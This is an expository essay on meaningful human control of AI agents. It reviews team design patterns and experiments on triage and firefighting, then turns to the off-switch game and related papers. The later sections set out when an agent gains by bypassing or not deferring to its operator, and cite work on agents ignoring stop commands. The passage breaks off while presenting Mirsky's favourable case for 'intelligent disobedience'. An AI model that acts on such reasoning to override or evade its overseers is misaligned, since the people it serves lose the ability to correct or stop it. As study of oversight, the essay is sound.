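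The designer goes back to the table after every change. The team learned why this is necessary when it tried to automate grasping and lifting by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it during playback either. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the recording and see each movement in advance. Any error still meant abandoning the recording and making a new one, so in the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

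In the five hose runs of the competition, the team played 50 such recordings. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed to do what they were meant to, but the team recovered each time. It won the competition with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. That doesn't prove that the analysis caused the win, since the teams also differed in their walking software and much else, and members of the winning team wrote the paper. The history of the recording is better evidence, because the same team made the same movements more and less open to the operator, and the table had already indicated where the closed version would fail.

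The leader could use the same table for replies to journalists. The agent writes well and can usually tell from the files that a paper is unpublished, but it has no record of a promise she made to a collaborator over lunch. So she needs to see which projects the agent treats as open for discussion, know that it will ask before mentioning any other, and be able to change the list at once. She doesn't need to read every reply. This is one way to reach the high automation and high control that Shneiderman calls for, although it works only if she remembers to update the list after making such a promise.

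### Five patterns of control

An interdependence analysis starts from scratch for each task. A designer may prefer to start from a team design pattern, which is a reusable description of who does what and who decides what in a team of people and machines. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) describe five such patterns in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, and ask what the person in each must know or be able to do for the control to be meaningful.

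| Pattern | How people control the machine | What it asks of them | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs it as it acts | An accurate understanding of the present situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several people direct it together | A complete understanding between them, though each may have only part of it | The Reaper drone and its crew |
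| Prior | A person prescribes its actions beforehand | The ability to foresee the situations it will meet | The Harpy, a weapon that searches for a radar and attacks it |
| Goal-based | A person gives it a goal and it chooses the actions | The same foresight, plus knowing how it turns goals into actions | Fictional drones that hunt people by face |
| Teaming | Person and machine coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in it, and readiness to step in | A house search by soldiers and robots |

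An operator's job can become harder even when she does less. In the prior pattern, she makes the moral decisions in advance, so her control depends on how well she foresees what the machine will encounter. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine an operator who sends a drone over a village on a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession she didn't anticipate, she may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone follows its route exactly. This is why the Harpy's designers limited its search to two hours and didn't design it for cities.

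With goal-based control, the operator also has to know how the machine will interpret the goal. A driver who enters a destination into a navigation system can do this without knowing how the software works, because she knows the roads and expects the route to obey traffic rules. The operator of the fictional drones would have to know what they do when bystanders surround the target or when two people look alike. The chapter concludes that an operator probably couldn't know this, so the drones fail the test.

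The secretary agent needs more than one pattern. "Never mention the grant to journalists" is prior control, while "keep my inbox under control" is goal-based control, which requires the leader to predict how the agent will handle a distressed student or an impatient editor. She may be good at prior control and bad at goal-based control. The five patterns are a selection from 27 combinations. A designer can choose whether to control actions, goals or joint activity, whether to do so beforehand, in real time or as needed, and whether control lies with one person, several people, or people and machines. Lane assistance in cars, where driver and machine steer together, is one of the combinations outside the five.

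van Diggelen and colleagues advise against moving down the table without a compelling reason, such as a poor connection, a need for speed or a large number of machines. Each step makes the system harder to design and test and makes it harder to say who is responsible. Their advice seems right for the agent too. If the leader can write a precise rule, she shouldn't replace it with a goal merely because the agent is clever enough to interpret one.

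They also judged in 2025 that control through teaming was "not yet feasible", because AI systems showed only elementary team behaviour. That judgement is quickly becoming outdated, since coding agents now propose plans, take corrections and report on their progress. These behaviours do not establish whether an operator's trust in such an agent is justified.

### Supervision or teaming

Writing in *AI and Ethics*, Tsamados and colleagues think supervisory control fits present-day AI poorly and would make teaming central. A supervisor exercises what they call negative control, stepping in to correct the system when something goes wrong. They also want positive control, in which the person contributes regularly to what the system does. In teaming, as they define it, tasks and roles change during the work and the result comes from the collaboration.

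Tsamados and colleagues set out four requirements, adapted from research on cooperative AI. One is that operator and machine need *shared representations*, a common understanding of the task, of each other's roles and abilities, and of the limits within which each should act. Without this understanding, neither can tell when the other has gone outside those limits. Tsamados and colleagues think this is probably the hardest requirement for current AI to meet, because its internal workings are difficult to interpret.

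*Communication* has to run both ways. The leader tells the agent that she is about to travel and will answer slowly, and the agent tells her that it has lost access to her calendar or is unsure about a message.

*Commitment* means fixing some behaviour so that others can rely on it even when roles change. The agent might commit not to cancel any meetings in the week before a grant deadline. If it cancels one anyway, the leader has a clear sign that it is malfunctioning or that somebody has tampered with it. This commitment is narrower than the Basic Compact, teamwork researchers' term for a general agreement to keep working together.

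The parties also need *conventions*, which people can set at the start or develop through repeated work. After a few months, for example, "deal with this" may come to mean "write a draft and wait". Conventions reduce the need for explanation and make behaviour more predictable. Tsamados and colleagues suggest that conventions could also help define the conditions in which an agent should operate, as a team learns which situations call for restraint.

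The evidence that this would give people more control is limited. Tsamados and colleagues concede that research on teaming has mostly been about performance and that human control is not central to it. They cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments, which found that researchers had worked mainly in laboratories, with simulated command centres, emergency rescues and other computer games. Most studies were also short, which is a particular problem for studying conventions, since these may take months to develop. The field also lacks clear measures of whether a team's behaviour is legally and socially acceptable.

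Some research does aim at control. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) designed a software layer intended to keep meaningful human control over an existing autonomous system by adding team behaviours, such as deciding what a person needs to hear and explaining a choice. They used it to build a prototype for directing a swarm of surveillance drones, which they presented as a proof of concept and tested only in simulation. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured control itself under different team designs in a simulated pandemic triage.

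The case against supervision is stronger than the case for teaming. The accidents that Tsamados and colleagues cite show that supervisors can lose awareness of the situation, but not that a team with changing roles would have done better. Changing roles at the wrong moment could itself confuse a person about what she should be watching.

The contrast between teaming and supervision may also be too sharp. One definition of teaming that Tsamados and colleagues quote requires that the person can intervene in the machine's work, revise its goals and add constraints, all of which a supervisor does. An agent could communicate and keep its commitments while the leader remains clearly in charge, and most of the four requirements would improve her supervision.

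### Does a teammate share the blame?

Shneiderman objects to the idea of machines as teammates, and cites Johnson and colleagues' work as an example. He thinks that computers should support what people do, and that designers who stop thinking of computers as partners will build better tools and be clearer about human responsibility.

Some of the evidence for his worry comes from supporters of teaming. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more parties share control, and that indirect control gives a person more opportunity to evade responsibility. Tsamados and colleagues report that people feel less in control as automation increases and may disengage morally from the results. They use this as an argument against supervision, but it could apply equally to a team whose members are unsure whose turn it is to act.

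Suppose the leader and her agent share the task of declining meetings, passing it back and forth as her workload changes, and a student in serious trouble receives a curt refusal. In a human team, she could ask her assistant to answer for it. But only a person can meet the tracing condition, and Tsamados and colleagues accept that an AI system cannot be morally accountable. Calling the agent a teammate therefore does not add anyone who can take the blame.

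The objection applies more to the word than to the techniques. The operator in the robotics competition could see, predict and redirect what the robot did, and nobody had to treat the robot as responsible for dropping the hose. Changing roles are harder to defend, because a person can lose track of which tasks are hers. A designer can reduce that risk by requiring a person to authorise each transfer of a task and by recording when it happened. If the leader hands over refusals while she is travelling, she should have to say so, and the log should show when she took them back.

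## Experiments on how the division of tasks affects control

Several research groups have tried to measure how the division of tasks between a person and an agent affects the person's control. The most direct attempt is the pandemic triage experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They ran it in February 2021, when many people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon run out of beds, and published it in 2025.

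### The triage experiment

Twenty-one volunteers aged 19 to 47 played a hospital physician. All had higher education, and none worked or studied in medicine. In each round they sent 16 fictitious patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. They had too few beds, three in intensive care and six on the ward, and patients could die while waiting. A card gave each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants followed simplified Dutch crisis guidelines, which favoured health workers infected on duty, for example. They used their own judgement where the guidelines didn't settle a case.

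Everyone first worked alone, and then with an agent under three team design patterns in random order:

- In the advice design, the agent showed statistics about earlier patients and recommended a decision, but the participant decided.
- In the shared design, the participant assigned some patients to the agent and triaged the rest. The agent handed back patients whose cases it rated as nearly equal.
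- In the instructed design, the agent triaged everyone by instructions it had received beforehand, and the participant could not influence its decisions.

The instructions were very thin. After working alone, participants answered a few questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count, and in which direction. The agent then gave each patient a score:

score = symptoms + (fitness + age + gender + marital status + profession) / 5

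Symptoms added 1 to 3 points, and each other factor added between −1 and 1. A score of at least 3 meant intensive care, at least 2 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home. If a participant favoured older people, women, married people and care workers, a single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 1.2 and go home. A married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness would score 2.6 and get a ward bed, if one was free.

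Van den Bosch and colleagues divided control into three components and measured each separately.

| Component | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control | The person feels in control | Ratings of statements about overview, time pressure and the quality of decisions, plus contentment with four randomly chosen decisions |
| Normative control | The team follows rules set by an outside authority | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse judged to fit the guidelines |
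| Moral control | The team follows the person's own values | Whether patients with the characteristics the participant favoured received more care |

### What the triage experiment found

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that the advice and shared designs made participants more engaged, let them exercise more control and improved compliance with the guidelines. They also conclude that the instructed design lowered participants' moral load. Their detailed results support some of these conclusions better than others.

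The evidence on compliance is the clearest. Across all conditions, only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, partly because there was a shortage of beds. The design significantly affected compliance (F(3, 60) = 18.79). Compliance was highest in the shared design, followed by the advice design, and was significantly higher in both than in the instructed design. More of the simulated patients also survived.

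Participants did not report significantly more control in any condition. A Friedman test, which compares how each person's ratings rank the conditions, gave 6.17 for felt control and 3.74 for contentment with the decisions, both below the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5% level. With about twenty people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The conclusion that people exercised more control therefore rests on the compliance figures and the set-up, since nobody could intervene in the instructed design. As for engagement, participants liked the instructed design least, and several told the experiment leader they felt less involved.

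Moral load means the effort of weighing moral principles. Participants rated it using statements about, for example, having made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients." Moral load was lowest in the instructed design. This could mean that the work was less distressing, or that people no longer felt answerable for it, which would weaken the case that the design meets the tracing condition.

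An earlier study of the same kind of task (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) favours the more worrying explanation. Its participants were medical experts, who found the task plausible. According to Van den Bosch and colleagues, the experts tended to dissociate themselves from the agent's decisions even though the researchers had told them to stay critical. Medical training may not prevent people from feeling less responsible when an agent makes the decisions.

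### What each measure can miss

A team can comply with guidelines without anyone controlling it, because the agent may happen to do what the guidelines require. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept this and call compliance a weak measure. A bigger problem is that compliance was lowest in the round where participants worked alone and made every decision themselves. If compliance measured control over the agent's decisions, people would have had the least control when there was no agent. Compliance seems mainly to measure how well the team did the job.

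People can also break a guideline on purpose. Some participants may have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone sicker. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free, so such a choice counted as a violation even though it was a clear exercise of control.

Ratings of felt control have a different weakness. A participant can agree that the team distributed care well without having any say in it. Participants also reported little time pressure and a good overview, but many told the experiment leader that the task was difficult, and some worried whether they had done the right thing.

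Average scores on the measure of moral control were close to zero in every condition, between −0.22 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to their questions, which asked about values in the abstract. The scoring must also be partly responsible, because in the instructed design the agent's formula contained the participant's stated values and its decisions still averaged −0.14. The formula gave symptoms far more weight than social factors, but the measure ignored symptoms. Since the measure missed values built into a formula, it was unlikely to detect them in a person's decisions.

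A test based on the tracking condition would work better. For instance, researchers could remove the priority for health workers halfway through a round and count how many decisions changed.

### Firefighting agents and unnoticed decisions

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) asked five experts on meaningful human control whether outcomes show that a person has control. They regarded good outcomes as indirect evidence at most, and one pointed out that a bad outcome can also occur when the person in control makes a mistake. Two of them were less concerned about unnecessary interventions than about the hit rate, the share of situations needing intervention in which the operator intervenes. All five wanted to know why an operator had failed to notice a moral decision, because someone who had no means of noticing it should not be blamed.

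Verhagen then ran an experiment, first published in 2025, with 72 people recruited from a university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised two simulated robots in turn as they searched burning offices for victims. Some decisions had moral weight, such as whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building. The robots predicted the moral sensitivity of each decision on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas fitted to other people's ratings. The less autonomous robot left decisions with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5 to the participant, while the more autonomous robot left only those above 5. Participants could take over any decision or hand it back.

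The less autonomous agent left 71% of decisions to people, and the more autonomous one left 19%. Of the 72 participants, 34 did not notice a difference between the agents, even though they had worked with both within about an hour. This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that people can misjudge how much control they have.

Participants also rarely used their power to intervene. In an earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with an agent making decisions when the sensitivity of those decisions reached about 4.2. When the more autonomous agent kept decisions at or above that level for itself, participants took over only 27% of them on average. Leaving a decision to the agent was not necessarily a failure, since the threshold reflects average comfort and most participants' teams rescued every victim. But the result suggests that the ability to intervene should not be treated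 as proof of control.

Participants took over more decisions when the agent explained the likely consequences of each option than when it showed which features had affected its prediction or gave no further information. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Verhagen also gave each participant an overall control score, made up of felt control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate intervention and felt moral responsibility. The score was simply the lowest of the five:

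control = min(felt control, awareness, understanding, intervention, responsibility)

Taking the lowest value makes sense because a person who understands an agent perfectly but never corrects it is not in control of it. The average score was 50.6 out of 100 with the less autonomous agent and 46.9 with the more autonomous one. This difference is significant but small, and it is partly due to the scoring. On the intervention component, a participant who never intervened lost points for missed decisions with the more autonomous agent but lost nothing with the less autonomous one.

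The components are more informative than the total. Felt control was the weakest component in 26% of cases with the less autonomous agent, compared with 12% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen attributes the difference to the extra mental work of making more decisions, so people can feel less in control when they have more decisions to make.

In a smaller study with a real robot, Verhagen compared steering by joystick with a system in which the robot proposed three destinations and the person chose one. The four people who tried the system in person liked it very much, but 26 people who watched videos rated it worse than the joystick on workload, situation awareness and usability. Four users are too few to settle which arrangement is better, but the difference between the groups is a reason to be careful with studies in which people judge an arrangement they haven't tried.

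### Adjusting autonomy during the task

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that changed its autonomy as it worked, whereas the triage designs stayed fixed throughout a round. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, sorted documents and books with the agent in a simulated office. They had to cooperate with it because only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could fetch their labels.

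Four groups had an agent with a fixed level of autonomy. When a problem or a more urgent job came up, one group's agent ignored it or stopped, another's asked what to do, a third's suggested an action and waited, and a fourth's acted without asking. The fifth group's agent switched between these responses. For instance, it answered the door on its own but asked for instructions when it was unsure which label the person needed.

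Salikutluk and colleagues report that teams with the adaptive agent performed best. Those teams averaged 220 points, against 197 to 211 for the others, but none of the score differences was significant. Accepted deliveries did clearly increase with both the adaptive agent and the most autonomous one.

The records of what participants did are more relevant to control. They gave an average of about 30 commands to the agent with no autonomy and 17.5 to the adaptive one. Fewer commands could mean that the agent already did what people wanted or that they had stopped directing it, and the count alone doesn't show which. When the agent asked what to do, people responded only 27% of the time. Some said they had been too busy to see the messages, and a request for instructions doesn't give people control if they don't notice it.

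When the most autonomous agent brought the wrong label, some participants ordered it to fetch another, but others switched to a document that matched the label. Those who switched were now following the agent's plan, but this barely affected the score because switching took little time. Participants were much less willing to change course when the agent openly suggested it, and many felt that such suggestions interrupted their own plans.

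More recent work still measures performance more often than control. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary study in a flight simulator. Average mission performance rose from 64% without assistance to 81% with an ordinary autopilot and 89% when an AI proposed taking over and the person flying could refuse. Reported workload also fell. These results don't establish how much control the person kept, because someone who accepted every proposal without thinking could have produced the same figures.

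### Wanting control and having it

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, separated knowing how an agent will behave from being able to choose its behaviour, which usually go together. They recruited 116 people online to play a cooking game with an AI partner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The partner had settings that encouraged or discouraged two behaviours, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. In some rounds participants chose the settings, in others they could see but not change them, and in others the settings were hidden.

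People found the partner more predictable when they could see its settings, and being able to choose the settings did not increase this further. But with the score held constant, they rated a partner they could control as more effective and enjoyable than one with visible, fixed settings, by a little under one point on a 21-point scale. When offered a choice of partner for the last round, they most often picked the controllable one.

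On three of the five kitchen layouts, participants tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings earned as many points or more. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people will give up points for a more predictable partner. When participants had chosen the partner's settings themselves, they also responded more strongly to whether the partner followed those settings.

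The settings in this game gave people some real control, because they changed what the partner had learned to do. But the ratings measure how people felt about the partner, and people rated it as more effective even after the analysis adjusted for the score. A seller could therefore make an agent seem better by adding controls that do very little. For example, the research-group leader might enjoy using a slider marked "tone" but still have no influence over which students her agent turns away.

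### Do the results apply to language-model agents?

The ranking of the triage designs probably applies least to current language-model agents. It depended on a formula that could not plan ahead or accept an instruction such as "keep one bed free for tonight". A language-model agent can accept that instruction and ask about it beforehand, so the experiment may underestimate how much control people can exercise in advance. It may also overestimate that control, because the formula applied its instructions the same way every time, whereas a language-model agent may interpret an instruction differently from its operator, or follow it in one message and overlook it in another.

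The findings about people's attention seem more likely to carry over, because they depend less on how the agent works. In both the firefighting study and Anthropic's later experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, which used a language-model agent, people could have stepped in but mostly didn't, though the refusal and intervention rates aren't comparable. A fluent agent could make its operator less likely to step in by giving convincing reasons for a bad decision, or more likely to by explaining the consequences in terms the operator cares about.

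The experiments differ most from the research-group leader's situation in how long they lasted. A triage round had 16 patients and an office trial took eight minutes, whereas she may use her agent every day for years. Over that time, she might learn its weaknesses, or she might stop checking its work. She can at least test her impression of control more directly than a questionnaire would. At the end of a week, she could estimate how many meeting requests the agent had declined without asking her, and how many of those came from students, then compare her estimates with the log.

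## Putting shared goals before local goals

If the research-group leader saw in the log that the agent had turned away mostly students, she might search her instructions for a mistake and find none. In the week that Baum and colleagues imagine, the students lose out because their late requests compete with commitments already made to journalists and collaborators.

Suppose the leader has ten half-hour slots a week, and the agent gives each one to the first person with a reasonable request. By Monday evening, journalists and collaborators have taken all ten. On Wednesday, six students ask to see her, and the agent tells each of them that she is fully booked. The rule doesn't mention students, and each of the 16 decisions is hard to fault, but she supervises no students that week. To prevent this, the agent would have had to turn away a journalist on Monday while a slot was still free, which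 would look like a mistake to anyone judging by Monday's requests alone.

In a similar example from Baum and colleagues, the agent has a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript to a fellow researcher, but after half a dozen emails the manuscript has circulated far more widely than the leader's duty of confidentiality allows.

In both cases the agent achieves a local goal, such as filling a slot or answering a request, but undermines the shared goal. The leader's commitment to her students is a distal reason, meaning one that is remote from any single reply, so an agent that considers only the current reply will keep missing it.

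### The Basic Compact

People who work together usually have an unspoken agreement that deals with such conflicts. Researchers on teamwork between people and machines named it the Basic Compact in 2004. The parties agree to coordinate, work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns. Typically, one or more of them relax their own shorter-term goals so that the team can reach its wider, longer-term ones. Those longer-term goals need not be the same for everyone. Runners in a relay team want the same result, while drivers on a motorway follow the rules of the road because each wants to get home safely.

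The parties have to maintain their agreement constantly by correcting each other's mistaken beliefs about the work and signalling if they intend to drop out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may have a good reason to break the usual rules, but turns on the hazard lights so other drivers know not to expect normal behaviour.

A machine that took part in such an agreement would have to accept the joint goal and its own role in reaching it. People would also need to be able to predict what it does and redirect it when priorities change. More adaptable machines are harder to predict. If the secretary agent keeps adjusting to the leader's habits on its own initiative, she may never learn what to expect from it.

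The machine also has to take part in *goal negotiation*. As a team member, it has to be able to reveal, discuss and revise its goals. Older planning software took a set of goals and produced a complete plan, as if nothing would change. On Monday evening, the secretary agent could tell the leader that the week is full, that students usually start asking on Wednesday, and that it could move one of the journalists. She might agree, or reply that the students can wait until her grant application is finished. Either way, she would have settled the conflict before the agent refused anyone.

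Finally, the machine has to signal when it can no longer do its part, preferably before it fails. An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on one wing without the crew noticing. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over late and unprepared. A secretary agent creates the same problem if it copes with an overfull diary by becoming stricter about who gets a meeting without telling anyone. But the Compact also commits everyone to limiting the effort that coordination takes, so an agent that negotiated every slot would violate it too.

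The researchers doubted that any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such an agreement, though they thought agents might one day take part as a young child or a novice does. Part of that judgement is now out of date, since language-model agents can discuss a goal, propose a compromise and report that they are stuck. But they may not keep to what they agreed. An agent that agrees on Monday to protect the students' time may still give away the last slot on Tuesday, so a tester would have to check its bookings rather than its answer.

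### Can an agent share a goal?

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more exact account of what it takes to share a goal. Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to avoid bumping into each other, but they aren't walking together. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) explains the difference with five conditions, using the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together. The last column applies these conditions to the leader and her agent.

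| Condition | The trip to Boston | The leader and her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each intends that both of them get there | Doubtful, because it is unclear whether an agent intends anything |
| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Neither plans to throw the other into the boot of a car | The agent can behave this way, by working through her decisions and not around them |
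| Each intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other | One helps with the luggage if the other needs it | The agent can do much of this while she is available |
| Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does | If one gives up the trip, so does the other | A designer can make the agent stop when she gives up the goal |
| All of this is largely in the open | Each can find out what the other intends | She can read its messages and log, but these may not reveal what governs its behaviour |

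The third condition explains what went wrong with the diary. Plans fit together, or "mesh", when all of them can succeed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, two people both intend to paint a house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple, so they don't yet share an intention to paint it. The leader and her agent both wanted a well-run diary, but her plan left room for students and the agent's did not.

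Whether the leader and the agent respond to each other during the work also matters. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies Bratman's earlier work to agents and uses his term "prepackaged cooperation" for people who fit their plans together in advance and then work separately. Two flatmates cooperate in this way if one vacuums before work and the other mops in the evening. For full cooperation, Bratman also required each to respond to what the other does along the way. When the leader writes instructions in the evening and the agent works through the night, their cooperation is at most prepackaged.

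Parts of Bratman's account make shared action easier for an agent. People can act together for different reasons, so the agent doesn't have to value supervision the way the leader does. People acting together also don't need to have obligations to each other. The members of a string quartet can coordinate superbly because each intends that they play together, even if they all deny having any such obligations.

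Whether this counts as sharing a goal depends partly on the definition. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for harm involving agents, concludes that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity and uses Bratman's five conditions to find where the illusion breaks down. That seems right about the first and last conditions, but Bratman offers the five as jointly sufficient for acting together, not as necessary. The leader and her agent could therefore fail one and still be acting together in some weaker sense.

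A bigger difference is that the leader has authority over the agent. As Cila notes, Bratman's account covers small groups of equals and leaves out cases such as an orchestra following its conductor. The leader is more like the conductor. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that nobody may leave a shared activity without the others' agreement, which some find implausible even among equals. It would be a bad rule for an agent, because the leader must be able to end the work without the agent's agreement. So "shared goal" here means a goal that the leader sets and the agent works towards.

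### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

An agent that works towards someone else's goal can be wrong about that goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether such an agent would have an incentive to let a person stop it. An agent with a fixed objective usually has an incentive to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off.

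The game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. U is the value of the action to the person, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot aims to make the person's result as good as possible, but it doesn't know U.

Suppose that the person knows U and always chooses well. She then allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot's choices have these expected values (E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible):

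- Without asking, the best it can do is max(E[U], 0).
- By deferring, it gets E[max(U, 0)].

The second value is never smaller than the first, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, the secretary agent might consider declining all of the leader's meetings until Friday so that she can finish a grant application. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that declining them would help her, with a value of +10, and a probability of 0.2 that a student urgently needs her, in which case declining them has a value of −20.

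- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Doing nothing: 0
- Deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The gain of 4 from deferring is the expected loss that the leader prevents by saying no in the bad case. The agent needs no special rule telling it to obey, because its goal is to avoid bad actions and the leader's refusal is evidence that the action is bad. This works only because her choice depends on U. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would yield 2, and the agent would do better to act.

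Real operators fall somewhere in between. Suppose the leader makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Deferring to her beats acting at once only while her error rate, e, is below one third. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 6.8, and if she errs four times in ten, it is worth 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

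Whether the agent has a reason to bypass the leader also depends on the kind of error she makes. Suppose she approved every good proposal but also 86% of the bad ones, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Deferring would still yield about 4.6, slightly more than acting. A leader who approves too readily never gives this agent a reason to bypass her, although she adds very little protection. If she instead caught every bad proposal but refused more than half of the good ones, deferring would yield less than 4, and the agent would have a reason to bypass her.

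Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but that too much uncertainty makes an agent ineffective. They also found that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from, and an agent with an email account can take a great many actions.

### Objections to the off-switch game

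The argument for deferring is weakest when an agent is confident. In an example from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because asking gains so little, Rob does better to book without asking once the chance of misreading Alice exceeds about 1.2%. She might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her.

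The same calculation gives a general rule. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases in which an action is good, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad. If acting looks worthwhile overall, deferring is better only when

e < L / (G + L)

In the grant example, this is 4/12, or one third. If the secretary agent were 99% sure that clearing the diary would help, the figure would be 0.2/10.1, or about 2%, and few operators are that reliable. The more convinced the agent is, the less an operator's objection can change its choice, even if the agent is wrong.

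Neth thinks this defeats the purpose of the model, which was to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If people sometimes send misleading signals, the agent's deference depends on its *prior*, its initial beliefs about what they want, and getting the prior right is presumably just as hard. An agent with an odd prior could listen to the leader, conclude that she was mistaken and carry on. This is probably the most damaging objection, because an operator most needs a stop button when the agent is confidently wrong.

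Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a simple programming mistake can make an agent ignore an instruction to stop. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the game. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the agent's objective contains a sign error, which can make it count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. With that risk, the person's expected result is negative whatever she tells the agent to do. If the designer hard-codes the agent to stop on command, the person can achieve an expected result of 0.9, but this safeguard fails if the agent can find a route on which nobody gets the chance to give the command. Carey concludes that a stop should depend on one small, verified component and not on the correctness of everything the agent believes about human values.

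The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the agent knows whether the code is for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

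| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and waits only for new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an agent that has exactly the same goals as the user, and knows that she is perfectly rational, can do better by sometimes not asking her.

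The agent could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then allow only the two matching combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But in some cases, allowing only limited communication or giving the person more information makes it optimal for the agent to defer less. The secretary agent should therefore send the leader its proposal with all the information relevant to her decision, not only a question with a yes button.

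Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their game, which treats the person as the only source of information about what she wants. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. A secretary agent with access to years of the leader's email has many such sources.

The game also covers only one decision, which matters for the refused students. Suppose that each refusal saves the leader half an hour, worth +1 by itself, but that six refusals in a week do damage worth −20. If the agent asks her about each refusal separately, she correctly judges each to be worth +1 and approves all six. The week's total is then −14, even though the agent deferred every time. Deference would protect the students only if the agent proposed the whole week's diary for her approval. Similarly, Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more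 often than single commands.

Neth adds that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so the game describes an incentive and doesn't predict what a given agent will do. Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run and so would have no reason to resist a shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when to use limited human oversight, setting aside what the person wants. For a designer, the safest reading of this work is that uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to ask, but the stop button should work even when the agent sees no reason to stop.

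### When an agent should disobey

Everything so far has favoured the operator's decision over the agent's. But under the Basic Compact, each party agrees to relax its short-term goals for the sake of the shared one, and an instruction can itself express a short-term goal. If the leader tells her agent to decline every meeting until Friday, and this will harm a student she has promised to help, an agent that puts the shared goal first seems to have a reason to disobey her.

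Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that agents should sometimes do so. The model is a guide dog, which refuses an order to cross the road when a car is coming. The dog is still serving its handler, who wants to get to the other side alive. Mirsky argues that strict obedience limits what a machine can contribute to a team, particularly when its judgement is better than a person's. An earlier framework by Mirsky and Peter Stone divides intelligent disobedience into five steps, which would apply to the secretary agent like this:

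1. *Global objectives.* The agent keeps hold of the leader's standing goals, including the supervision of her students.
2. *Local objectives.* It works out what she wants now, which is time to write.
3. *Plan recognition.* It infers how she means to get it, by having no meetings until she submits the grant application on Friday.
4. *Consistency check.* It compares the plan with both sets of objectives and finds a conflict, because a student needs her signature by Thursday.
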